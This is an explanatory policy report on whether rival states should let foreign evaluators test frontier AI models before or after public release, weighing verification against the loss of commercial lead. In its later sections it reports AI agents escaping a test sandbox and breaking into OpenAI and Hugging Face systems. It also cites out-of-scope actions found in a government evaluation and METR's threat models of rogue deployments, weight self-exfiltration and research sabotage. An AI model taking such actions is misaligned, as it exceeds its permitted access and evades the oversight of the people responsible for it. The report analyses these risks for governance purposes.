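# Access to AI models before or after release in agreements between rival states

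## Model access, release and capability limits

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence use a new model internally first, and often show it to a few chosen outsiders before releasing it to the public. If rival states such as the United States and China agreed to limit these models, or to test them for dangers, each would want to check what the other had built. The most direct way is to let foreign evaluators use and test the model. The governments would then have to decide whether to give evaluators access before or only after public release. Access before release may teach a rival something that its own companies have not yet managed, but testing after release may come too late to prevent harm.

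A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the limit of current abilities. In practice, it is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *Release* is the date a model becomes available to the public, either as a service (users send requests, and the weights stay on the developer's machines) or as weights to download.

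### From training to public release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, went through nearly all the stages that can come before that date. Anthropic describes them in its *System Card* (2026), the kind of report that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic took "snapshots" of the model at various points in training, which also produced a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems once employees began using it. For the first time, therefore, the company held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use. The review went well, and employees received the first early version on 24 February 2026.

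Anthropic also had several outside groups, including government bodies, test the model for dangers involving cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that measure what AI systems can do, tested it before any customer had access. Then, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It instead gave the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work.

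On 9 June, Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This was fifteen weeks after employees first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, as two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and when a user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead.

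Even public access was withdrawn after release. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both configurations for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The company could comply only by switching them off for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, as The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A foreign evaluator who relied on public access would have lost it for about two and a half weeks.

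### What "before deployment" can mean

Developers and governments often speak of "pre-deployment" testing. For Mythos Preview, this could refer to at least two dates, six weeks apart: 24 February, when Anthropic's employees started using the model, and 7 April, when the company announced access for its partners. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts and finds that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. Two governments could therefore sign a text that requires tests "before deployment" and sincerely disagree about which date they had agreed to.

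The difference between access before and after release matters more if some models are never released. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, will stay inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as they are in use. An obligation that begins at release would never apply to a model that is only used internally.

Giving a model to selected partners also blurs the line between unreleased and released models. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that it decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" but not to make it generally available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a rival American model, was also released in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, on 3 September 2026, and paying users and software developers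 were to follow "in the coming days". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had explained that the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions would at first go only to a group of testers.

Of these dates, public availability is the easiest for a foreign government to observe, so it is a good one to count from. *Pre-release access* then means an outside evaluator's use of a model before the public can use it, even if the developer's staff already use it. *Post-release access* means an outside evaluator's use of a model that the public can already use, possibly with deeper access than the public has.

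### How deep the access goes

An evaluator with *black-box* access sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as any customer does, with the developer's safeguards on. A deeper kind of access removes the safeguards. The developer may switch off its *classifiers*, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, or supply a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. The deepest kind is *white-box* access, which lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. An evaluator with black-box access may learn only how well the safeguards work. The evaluator needs one of the deeper kinds to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

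Access to a model can be early or late and deep or shallow, and real cases fall in every combination. Anthropic gives outside evaluators early and fairly deep access. They test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and the company takes their findings into account when it decides on a launch. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, but it could not properly check whether the safeguards in the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the fault that concerned the institute, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

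Access varies just as widely after release. The British institute, usually known as AISI, can get developers to switch off their cyber classifiers because they trust it as a testing partner. In the summer of 2026 it used models with the classifiers off and access to the open internet for a routine assessment. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. One of the models was Mythos 5, whose weights the public had already used under the name Fable 5. Norwegian analysts without this access concluded in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic had published, partly because these depended on the company's internal testing frameworks.

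A treaty that fixed only the date of access would leave the type of access open. An owner could admit foreign evaluators months before release but give them only a filtered chat window, or make them wait until release and then remove every filter. Early evaluations can also be rushed. Outside partners who assessed how well an early snapshot of Mythos Preview could do AI research had so little time that Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

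### Verification, and the rules it would serve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines *verification* as checking that all parties follow the rules they have agreed on. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that the check should not compromise the AI system's security or expose proprietary information. This condition matters a lot between rivals, because a state could satisfy almost any inspector by handing over a copy of the model's weights, but doing so would give away what it wanted to protect.

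According to Baker and colleagues, an inspecting state has to confirm both that the other side's declared activities comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Access to a model helps only with declared activities, since evaluators cannot test a model they have not been told about. Even then, measuring whether the model has the required properties is not enough, because evaluators also need assurance that it is the model the owner actually uses. That assurance is difficult to get because every developer has earlier, weaker snapshots of its best model available.

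Models still need behavioural tests even when inspectors have white-box access. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems are not good enough to verify those workings reliably to another party.

What the evaluators would be looking for depends on the rule. The simplest is a *release limit*, which forbids the release of models above a stated capability. OpenAI's own safety policy contains a threshold that negotiators could borrow. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A release limit set there would keep any such model from the public. (The company does not use the threshold that way: it judged that Astra met it and released the model with stronger safeguards.)

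The drafters would have to decide whether a capability limit applies to the weights or to the product. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, so a limit on what the weights can do would treat them alike. If the limit applies to what the public can get out of the system, Fable 5 might pass where Mythos 5 fails. Evaluators would then need to examine the final configuration with its safeguards on, which the British institute could not properly do with GPT-5.5.

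A *possession limit* is stricter, since it forbids a state or its companies from training or using a model above the limit, even internally. The usual example is a cap on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites one such proposal, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and Baker and colleagues point out that someone must still show separately that such a technical rule deals with the danger. However, inspectors can count operations during training. A capability limit is harder to apply at that stage, because a developer may not know what a model can do until training is well advanced.

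A *duty to test* does not in itself forbid any model. Baker and colleagues describe a version that applies before wide release, in which the owner must run specified tests of how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the owner must reduce it and show by further tests that it has done so. The same duty could begin earlier, before internal use. OpenAI has imposed something like this on itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists among the company's precautions a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check of whether the model acts as its developers intend, which must come before staff use the model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview served a similar purpose. Both companies were checking themselves, but a treaty would have to involve an outside party.

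Under each rule, an evaluator has one deadline for preventing a breach and another for discovering it, and both vary by rule. Discovering a breach after it has happened still has some value, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this kind of deterrence among the functions of verification. But discovery does not make every breach reversible. A company can withdraw a service, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall model weights that others have already downloaded.

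The last chance to prevent a breach of a release limit is shortly before the release date. That date is irrelevant to a possession limit, which forbids the training itself, so an evaluator who first sees the finished model can at most stop the owner from using it. Where an agreement requires testing, evaluators need dated records as well as access to the model, because examining it later can show what it does but not whether it was tested earlier. The dates in the table are reconstructed from the wording of the rules, not taken from a published scheme, and they assume that the owner has declared the model.

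| Rule | To prevent a breach, the evaluator must see the model | To detect a breach, the evaluator can see the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release limit | Before public release, with enough time to finish the tests | At any time after release, while the model or a faithful copy remains available |
| Possession limit | During training, before the model passes the limit; for a cap on computing power, the evaluator must inspect the training run itself | At any time while the owner keeps the weights, whether or not it ever releases them; for a cap on computing power, the evaluator also needs the training records |
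| Duty to test before release | Before public release | At any time after release, but only with dated test records; on release day itself if the evaluator was supposed to run the test |
| Duty to test before internal use | Before the developer's staff begin to use it | At any time after internal use begins, but only with dated records of both the tests and the use |

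## The case that access before release is the costliest concession

Evaluators have to see a model before the public does to prevent a breach of any of these rules. A government whose companies lead the field has a good reason to refuse, because those companies' main advantage over foreign competitors is time, and early access gives some of it away. The argument that follows is a reconstruction of how such a government could defend its refusal, not the position of one published author.

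Any competitor can study a model once it is released, but until then only the developer and its chosen partners can. A rival state that obtains early access therefore gets something its companies could not buy, and it keeps what it has learned even if the agreement later collapses. Access after release gives away much less, because most of what the foreign evaluators would see is already on sale. So a government that wants to cooperate should offer generous access, but only after release.

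The US government seems to value seeing new models first. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give it a preview of some new models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview" and adds that a company that gives the US government early access may gain an advantage in winning government contracts. A company that had to give a rival government the same preview could not expect such a reward.

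### What a rival learns from an unreleased model

Even an evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers would learn several things that outsiders do not know:

- **That the model exists.** A foreign evaluator with access to Mythos Preview from its first internal use could have learned of its hacking abilities six weeks before the public did. Once a rival knows that something can be done, it takes less of a risk in spending money and computing power on it.
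- **How capable it is.** The evaluator can give the model the same tests as the rival's own unreleased models. The rival then knows how far behind it is, or that it has caught up.
- **When it will probably come out.** A deadline for finishing the tests gives this away. The date matters to competitors, who may want to release something first or change their prices. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex have the same release date, 5 February 2026. This may be a coincidence, but it shows how closely these companies compete.
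- **Which approaches work.** The model's speed, the length of its reasoning and the tasks at which it has improved all hint at where the developer put its effort. The rival can then skip some experiments that would have failed. These are only hints, since the answers do not show how the developer trained the model.
- **Where its safeguards fail.** Evaluators look for such failures on purpose. An honest team reports everything it finds, and the developer can fix the faults before release. A dishonest team could report some and keep the rest.

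Most of this knowledge loses its value at release, when everyone else can get it too, but a hidden fault in the safeguards becomes more useful once the model is a live product with millions of users. According to RUSI, the US justified its order against Fable 5 partly on the basis of this danger, citing a disputed *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

However, the rival may learn less than it hopes about how capable the model is. RUSI warns against assuming that pre-release access is inherently better, because tests at that stage cannot by themselves show how useful a model would be in a particular operation. Results also depend heavily on the tools that testers build around the model. A rival's evaluators would face the same limits as friendly ones, and a hurried team with an early snapshot could underestimate the model. That would make early access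 less harmful to the owner but also less useful for verification.

### What access after release adds

Once a model is on public sale, any customer can test its abilities, probe its safeguards and save its answers. A foreign evaluator with only the same filtered service learns almost nothing more. The main benefit of a treaty at this stage is that it could oblige the owner to keep the service open to evaluators even during a suspension like that of Fable 5.

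Deeper access reveals more about a model. With the safeguards off, an evaluator can measure Fable 5's own abilities on the topics where customers get answers from a weaker model. White-box access would give the evaluator clues to the model's design, and test records would show how the developer reached results that outsiders cannot reproduce.

A government that fears these extras can give evaluators early access but limit its depth. The case against early access therefore has to rest only on what the rival gains from the head start.

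### Why companies value lead time

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business in American manufacturing about how companies profit from an invention before competitors copy it. The executives rated six methods from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"). Lead time, meaning a head start over competitors, rated highest for new production processes, with an average of 5.11. For new products it averaged 5.41, just behind sales and service efforts at 5.59. Patents to prevent copying averaged 3.52 for processes and 4.33 for products. Industries that rated lead time highly for their products also tended to rate sales and service highly, perhaps because a company that arrives first has time to win customers before others offer the same thing.

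Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, report a 1994 survey of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States, of which 1,478 responded. They asked each laboratory for what percentage of its recent innovations each method had worked, which is more concrete than asking for a general rating. For products, lead time averaged 53% and secrecy 51%, a statistical tie, and patents came last among the major methods at 35%. For processes, secrecy was clearly first at 51%, followed by the company's own manufacturing capabilities and then lead time at 38%. Computers are perhaps the closest industry in the survey to AI, and there lead time reached 61% for products.

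Cohen and colleagues point out that a firm may use these protections one after the other, relying on secrecy until a product goes on sale and then on patents, marketing and lead time. Early access would break an AI company's secrecy while the company still depends on it, and would then shorten its lead. This is probably the best evidence for the position, because it explains why a few weeks before release could matter more than the same number of weeks afterwards.

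But neither survey covered AI companies, and both recorded managers' opinions rather than measured profits. The ranking also changed between them, with secrecy rising from the least effective major way of protecting products to joint first. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015, which cover a wider range of businesses. It finds that few firms patent, although those that do carry out most of the research. It also finds large differences between industries, with high-tech firms more active in every form of intellectual property. The older surveys make it plausible that lead time matters a great deal to an AI developer, but they cannot show how much.

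The leads in those industries were also much longer. Levin and colleagues asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate a major new product that had no patent. In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical answer was one to three years. Thirty days is 3% to 8% of a lead that long. Leads in AI seem to last only months, so losing thirty days takes away a larger share.

### How much of the lead a month could cost

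A simple formula gives an upper limit. Let *L* be the owner's lead, meaning the number of days after release that the rival would need to match the model. Let *a* be the number of days before release on which the rival's evaluators get access. Let *c* be the share of that time which the rival can turn into progress that it would otherwise have made only after release. The rival then catches up *c* × *a* days sooner, and the owner loses this fraction of its lead:

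loss = *c* × *a* / *L*

If *c* is 1, a day with the unreleased model helps the rival's developers as much as a day with the released one. If *c* is 0, the evaluators learn nothing that the developers can use, perhaps because they are allowed to report only whether the model passed. The real value presumably lies in between, and it depends above all on whether the rival can collect enough answers to train its own model on them, a technique called *distillation*. The formula is only an illustration, and it counts only time.

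The case also depends on the size of the lead. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported on 29 May 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

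Comparisons between individual models are less precise than the average suggests. Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so it could be weaker or stronger than Gemini 3 Pro.

If the owner has a lead of four months, or about 120 days, giving a rival access 30 days before release would shorten that lead by at most a quarter. The rival would catch up 90 days after release instead of 120. If the rival could use only half of the early access period, the lead would shrink by an eighth.

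This four-month lag does not measure the United States' lead over China, because some downloadable models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. In a separate comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The table shows how much the choice between these lags matters, counting each month as 30 days.

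| Owner's lead | Loss from 30 days of early access if *c* = 1 | If *c* = 0.5 | If *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 7 months | 14.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 14 months | 7.1% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Sources disagree about whether a lead even exists. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed" and their models have repeatedly traded first place since early 2025. But Epoch AI counts every model at the frontier since 2023 as American. If Stanford is right, the formula no longer applies, because neither country has a lasting lead to lose. A single model could still be ahead for a few weeks, though, and early access might erase that entire lead.

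In this simple picture, if the rival sees every new model thirty days early, it learns what it can from them thirty days sooner. Its lag shrinks once and then stays at the new level. A government's losses would add up from one model to the next only if catching up sooner also made the rival's later research faster.

A more serious problem with the formula is that evaluators could use the model as well as study it. A team with an unreleased model that is good at cyberattacks could spend the month finding flaws in foreign software. Those flaws might be valuable even if the rival's own developers made no progress. The ceiling of *a*/*L* also assumes that evaluators get the same kind of access that customers will get later. If they get more, the rival may learn more from a day of early access than from a day with the released product, and *c* can exceed 1.

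### Timing against depth

The comparison so far has been between early and late access of the same depth. Calling early access the *costliest* concession is a stronger claim, because a state could also give evaluators deeper access to a model that is already released. The grid below is a reconstruction of what a rival would gain in each case. It assumes that the owner sells the model as a service and keeps the weights.

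| Depth of access | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered use, as customers have it | Knowledge of the model's existence, level and release date; a head start in studying its answers | Almost nothing new |
| Use with the safeguards off | The same head start, plus use of dangerous abilities that the public may never get | Use of the dangerous abilities |
| Inspection of weights and internal activity on the owner's premises | The same, plus early clues to the model's design | Clues to the model's design |
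| A copy of the weights | The model itself, before the owner has earned anything from it | The model itself, without safeguards and with no time limit |

In every row, a state gives up at least as much by granting access before release as by granting it after. The loss also grows from the top of the table to the bottom, and a copy of the weights is far more valuable than anything above it. If a state had to grant a rival either black-box use of an unreleased model or the weights of one it had just released, it would almost certainly choose the black-box use. Thirty days of black-box use would reduce a four-month lead by at most a quarter, whereas a rival with the weights and enough computers would match the model at once and eliminate the lead.

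Old weights, by contrast, lose value as the rival catches up by itself. With a four-month lead, handing over the weights 90 days after release would save the rival 30 days, as much as a month of early black-box access at *c* = 1. This comparison somewhat understates what the rival gains from the weights, because they also contain information about the model's design that it could use later. A government might still rather hand over a model it had already replaced than show its next one.

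Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so evaluators who receive a copy after release get nothing the public doesn't already have. For those developers, early access may be the most valuable thing they can offer short of their training methods and data. This matters for agreements between the United States and China because several leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish weights, while the leading American models are mostly closed. If both governments promised "full access after release", American companies would give up a great deal and those Chinese companies very little.

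This test supports only a narrower claim. For a given depth of access, the owner gives up more by granting it earlier, but a large increase in depth can easily be a bigger concession than granting access a few weeks earlier.

### Data centres and training methods

Other kinds of verification could reveal more than a model's answers or weights. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between AI chips, so inspectors could check whether a data centre was running only the work its owner had declared. If a rival managed to read that data directly, it might obtain the models, training data and code for everything running there, which is far more than it would learn from early access to a single model.

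The devices are supposed to prevent this by analysing the data without showing it to the inspectors. If they worked perfectly, the owner of a data centre could give up less by allowing an inspection than by granting a month of ordinary black-box access. They cannot yet be relied on to do this. Baker and colleagues write that network taps still pose technical, logistical and security challenges, and that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. They also warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information. A government could reasonably regard inspection with today's equipment as the larger concession, and change its mind if the technology improved.

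A rival could use training methods on all its future models, which is another reason that sharing them would be a major concession. The industry surveys support this. Companies in the 1994 survey protected their production processes mainly by secrecy, and executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated taking a product apart as a better way to learn about the product (4.83 out of 7) than about how it was made (4.07). By analogy, using a finished AI model teaches a rival more about what the model can do than about how to train another one. In the Levin survey, respondents in only 22 of 129 lines of business expected that a competitor could duplicate a major unpatented process within a year.

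Defenders of the position can answer that training methods do not belong on the list of likely concessions, because nobody needs them to test a finished model. That is a fair reply for a release limit, which evaluators can check by testing the model, but it is weaker for a possession limit. To enforce a cap on computing power, inspectors would have to examine the training run itself, which would bring them close to the methods even if they did not want to learn them.

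### What a trailing state has to lose

The argument from lead time applies mainly to the state that is ahead. If the trailing state's unreleased model is no better than models the leader already sells, the leader's developers have little to learn from it. The trailing state has no overall lead to lose and might gladly trade early access to its own models for early access to better ones. The leader would then give up much more than the trailing state under an agreement that imposes identical duties on both.

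Even so, the trailing state may have reasons to refuse. Its model could be worse overall but cheaper to run, or better at one important task. Its companies also compete with each other and with firms in third countries, and a leak could hurt them in that competition.

The model's capability level may be sensitive even if its methods are not. A weak result would damage the trailing state's bargaining position by showing the leader that it has time to wait. A strong result could provoke the leader into tighter restrictions. The United States already controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, and evidence that a rival was catching up might persuade it to extend those controls. Revealing an unreleased model could therefore harm a trailing state that depends on foreign chips, even though it has no lead to protect.

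## The case that access after release comes too late to verify a limit

If an agreement limits what each side may build, each government needs to know about the other side's best model, which may not be public yet and may never be. A public model shows only what its developer could already do some time ago. Foreign evaluators who wait until a model is on sale would therefore be too late to verify the limit, though both governments may prefer them to wait. Baker and colleagues make the central point in a footnote, where they say that inspectors who check only public AI products would miss large-scale uses that are not public, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unsafe research. The rest of the argument is this report's reconstruction.

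### A lower bound where the rule needs an upper bound

Suppose two states agree that neither may possess a model that scores above 160 on some index of capability, and the best model the first state has released scores 150. By testing that model, the second state's evaluators learn that the first state's developers can reach at least 150. They cannot learn from the test whether the first state has an unreleased model that scores above 160, so they cannot use it to confirm that the first state is complying.

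Let *P* be the score of the best model a state has released, *M* the score of the best model it possesses, and *L* the limit. The agreement requires *M* ≤ *L*. The state possesses every model it has released, so *M* ≥ *P*. If evaluators find that *P* is above *L*, *M* must be too, which proves a breach. If *P* is below *L*, *M* could still be above or below it, so tests of released models cannot prove that the state has complied.

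Even the public model may do more inside the company than outsiders can see. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a developer may let it change the company's code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed whenever it does such privileged work, even if the public can also use it.

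A state that wants to cheat can hide a forbidden model and keep releasing permitted ones. The evaluators would pass every model they saw, while the state used the hidden one to look for flaws in foreign software, speed up its AI research or even earn money. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects companies to hold back their largest model and distil it into cheaper ones for customers.

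A company loses sales when it holds a model back, and researchers disagree about how often companies will accept that loss. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

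The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a public model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers said that scarce computing power might be more valuable for the developer's own research than for serving customers. The main argument for release, also raised in 10, was that companies need revenue and have to satisfy investors. These are predictions by a small group (182 people were invited), so the exact split doesn't mean much. But a government that had decided to break a treaty could pay the developer for its lost sales, which would remove most of the commercial pressure to release.

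### How much the evaluators would miss

An honest developer also has models that it has not released yet. Let *g* be the release gap, the time between a model's first useful version inside the developer and its public release. Let *r* be the rate at which the developer's best model improves. On release day, evaluators see a model that first became useful *g* ago, and the developer has been working on better ones ever since. What they miss is roughly:

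unseen progress = *r* × *g*

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. If evaluators got access only at release, six months after a model's first internal use, for example, they would miss 7.5 points of progress. A state whose newest public model scored 155 could already have one at 162.5, above the limit of 160, even if it had not deliberately delayed any release. With a gap of fifteen weeks, the time from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5, they would miss about 4.3 points.

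Another common measure is the *task horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) over a release gap of *g* months. With a doubling time of four months and the same six-month gap, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the public model can handle ten-hour tasks, the internal one would handle tasks of about 28 hours. This is the same formula as before in different units, with a growth rate of a quarter of a doubling per month.

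Evaluators who get access *a* months before release miss *r* × (*g* − *a*) instead. The figures below use the same rates and six-month gap, and cover only declared models.

| When evaluators see the model | Months of progress they miss | Index points | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after release, if nothing newer is public | 9 | 11.25 | 4.8 times |
| On release day | 6 | 7.5 | 2.8 times |
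| 30 days before release | 5 | 6.25 | 2.4 times |
| Every three months, testing the best internal model each time | Up to 3 | Up to 3.75 | Up to 1.7 times |
| As soon as the model is useful internally | About 0 | About 0 | None |

Thirty days of early access would reduce the unseen progress by only a sixth but could shorten the owner's four-month lead by up to a quarter. For checking a possession limit, that looks like a poor trade. Access from the first internal use would eliminate the unseen progress, but with these numbers it would begin 180 days before release. A rival that could learn from the model at full speed would then catch up before the public saw it. A leading state therefore has most reason to refuse the access that would best verify a possession limit.

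Regular access might be a compromise, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of something close to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, regardless of release dates, and tentatively plans another round in late 2026. But the companies had chosen to work with METR, and any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its private information. A treaty that gave states the same option would be almost worthless.

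The formula treats progress as smooth, but models arrive in jumps. A developer that has just released its best model may have nothing better until a successor works, and in the meantime the evaluators miss very little. The rate *r* could also change. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their best models to automate AI research, so that those furthest ahead extend their lead. If they are right, *r* will be higher inside the leading developers than the public record suggests.

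An agreement might instead slow AI progress as a whole. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a treaty that bans much of this research, and informally estimates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, at most 0.75 points of it would go unseen in a six-month gap, instead of 7.5. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and a ban would hardly deter a secret programme run by the government that was supposed to enforce it.

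Negotiators could allow for release gaps if the gaps had a known maximum, but a cheating state's gap has none. With a maximum of six months, negotiators who wanted to keep every model below 160 could treat any public model above 152.5 as a sign that the state might have crossed the limit internally. But if a state released nothing new for a year while its developers worked at the usual pace, its best model would be 15 points higher than at the start, and its task horizon would be eight times as long.

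### Harm before release

Evaluators who recognised a forbidden model as soon as it went on sale might still be too late to prevent harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI with products such as cars and toys. Safety tests before sale work well for those products because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. According to METR, someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. The model could begin pursuing such goals during training.

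METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release or internal use. A company can end the danger from malicious customers by taking a model off the market, and the danger from internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can be stolen as long as they exist. This is an argument for limiting possession as well as release, and for evaluating models early. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still regards testing before public release as probably necessary, but not sufficient.

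Stix and colleagues concentrate on two larger dangers. In the first, a company has a model do research on later models without realizing that it secretly pursues its own goals, and the model gains more and more resources unnoticed. In the second, a company's models speed up its research so much that it acquires enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, and outsiders do not notice until it is too late. Stix and colleagues present these as scenarios and do not claim that either has happened. A rival state would have its own reason to fear the second, since the other side could gain a decisive advantage while its public models still looked ordinary.

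METR's pilot examined the first kind of danger by assessing whether AI agents inside the four companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected this to change considerably within months.

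In July 2026, OpenAI models caused harm outside the company before release. OpenAI was testing several models for cybersecurity skills when they escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI had started training runs for several such models in May and June, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

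An evaluator who waited for public release would never have seen this model. Neither would one whose right of access began thirty days before release, because there was no release date to count back from. A treaty meant to cover such a model would have to begin access at an event inside the company, such as the first internal use or a stage of training.

But earlier access might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's staff had full access, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI writes that one team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered. A foreign team with a few weeks and a list of standard tests could easily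 have missed the problem too.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI compares in size with the research model, also played a smaller part in the breach, so the danger did not come from one secret model alone. The breach happened during testing, when the models had fewer safeguards than public products do. More tests by foreign evaluators would create more chances for such accidents unless the developer first isolated the models better.

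### Models that nobody declares

Even if the leading state let foreign evaluators test every new model as soon as employees began to use it, the evaluators could judge only the models disclosed to them and would not know whether there were others. This is probably the best objection to the case for early access, because the leading state would have given up part of its lead and the rival would still lack the upper bound it wanted.

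According to Baker and colleagues, an undeclared model could come from a known data centre whose owner lies about some of its work, or from a data centre that the owner has kept secret. Evaluations of declared models would reveal neither. A cheater will choose whichever method is least likely to get it caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check:

chance of detection ≈ the lower of (chance for declared models, chance for undeclared models)

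Suppose evaluators with early access would notice 90% of breaches by declared models, while intelligence agencies and informants would uncover 20% of hidden ones. A cheating state will choose the method less likely to be detected, so it will hide its model and face a 20% chance of being caught. Raising detection for declared models to 99% would not change that chance, but raising it for hidden models to 40% would double it. Baker and colleagues add that this rule is only approximate, since a state might combine several small violations or find one method much more expensive than another.

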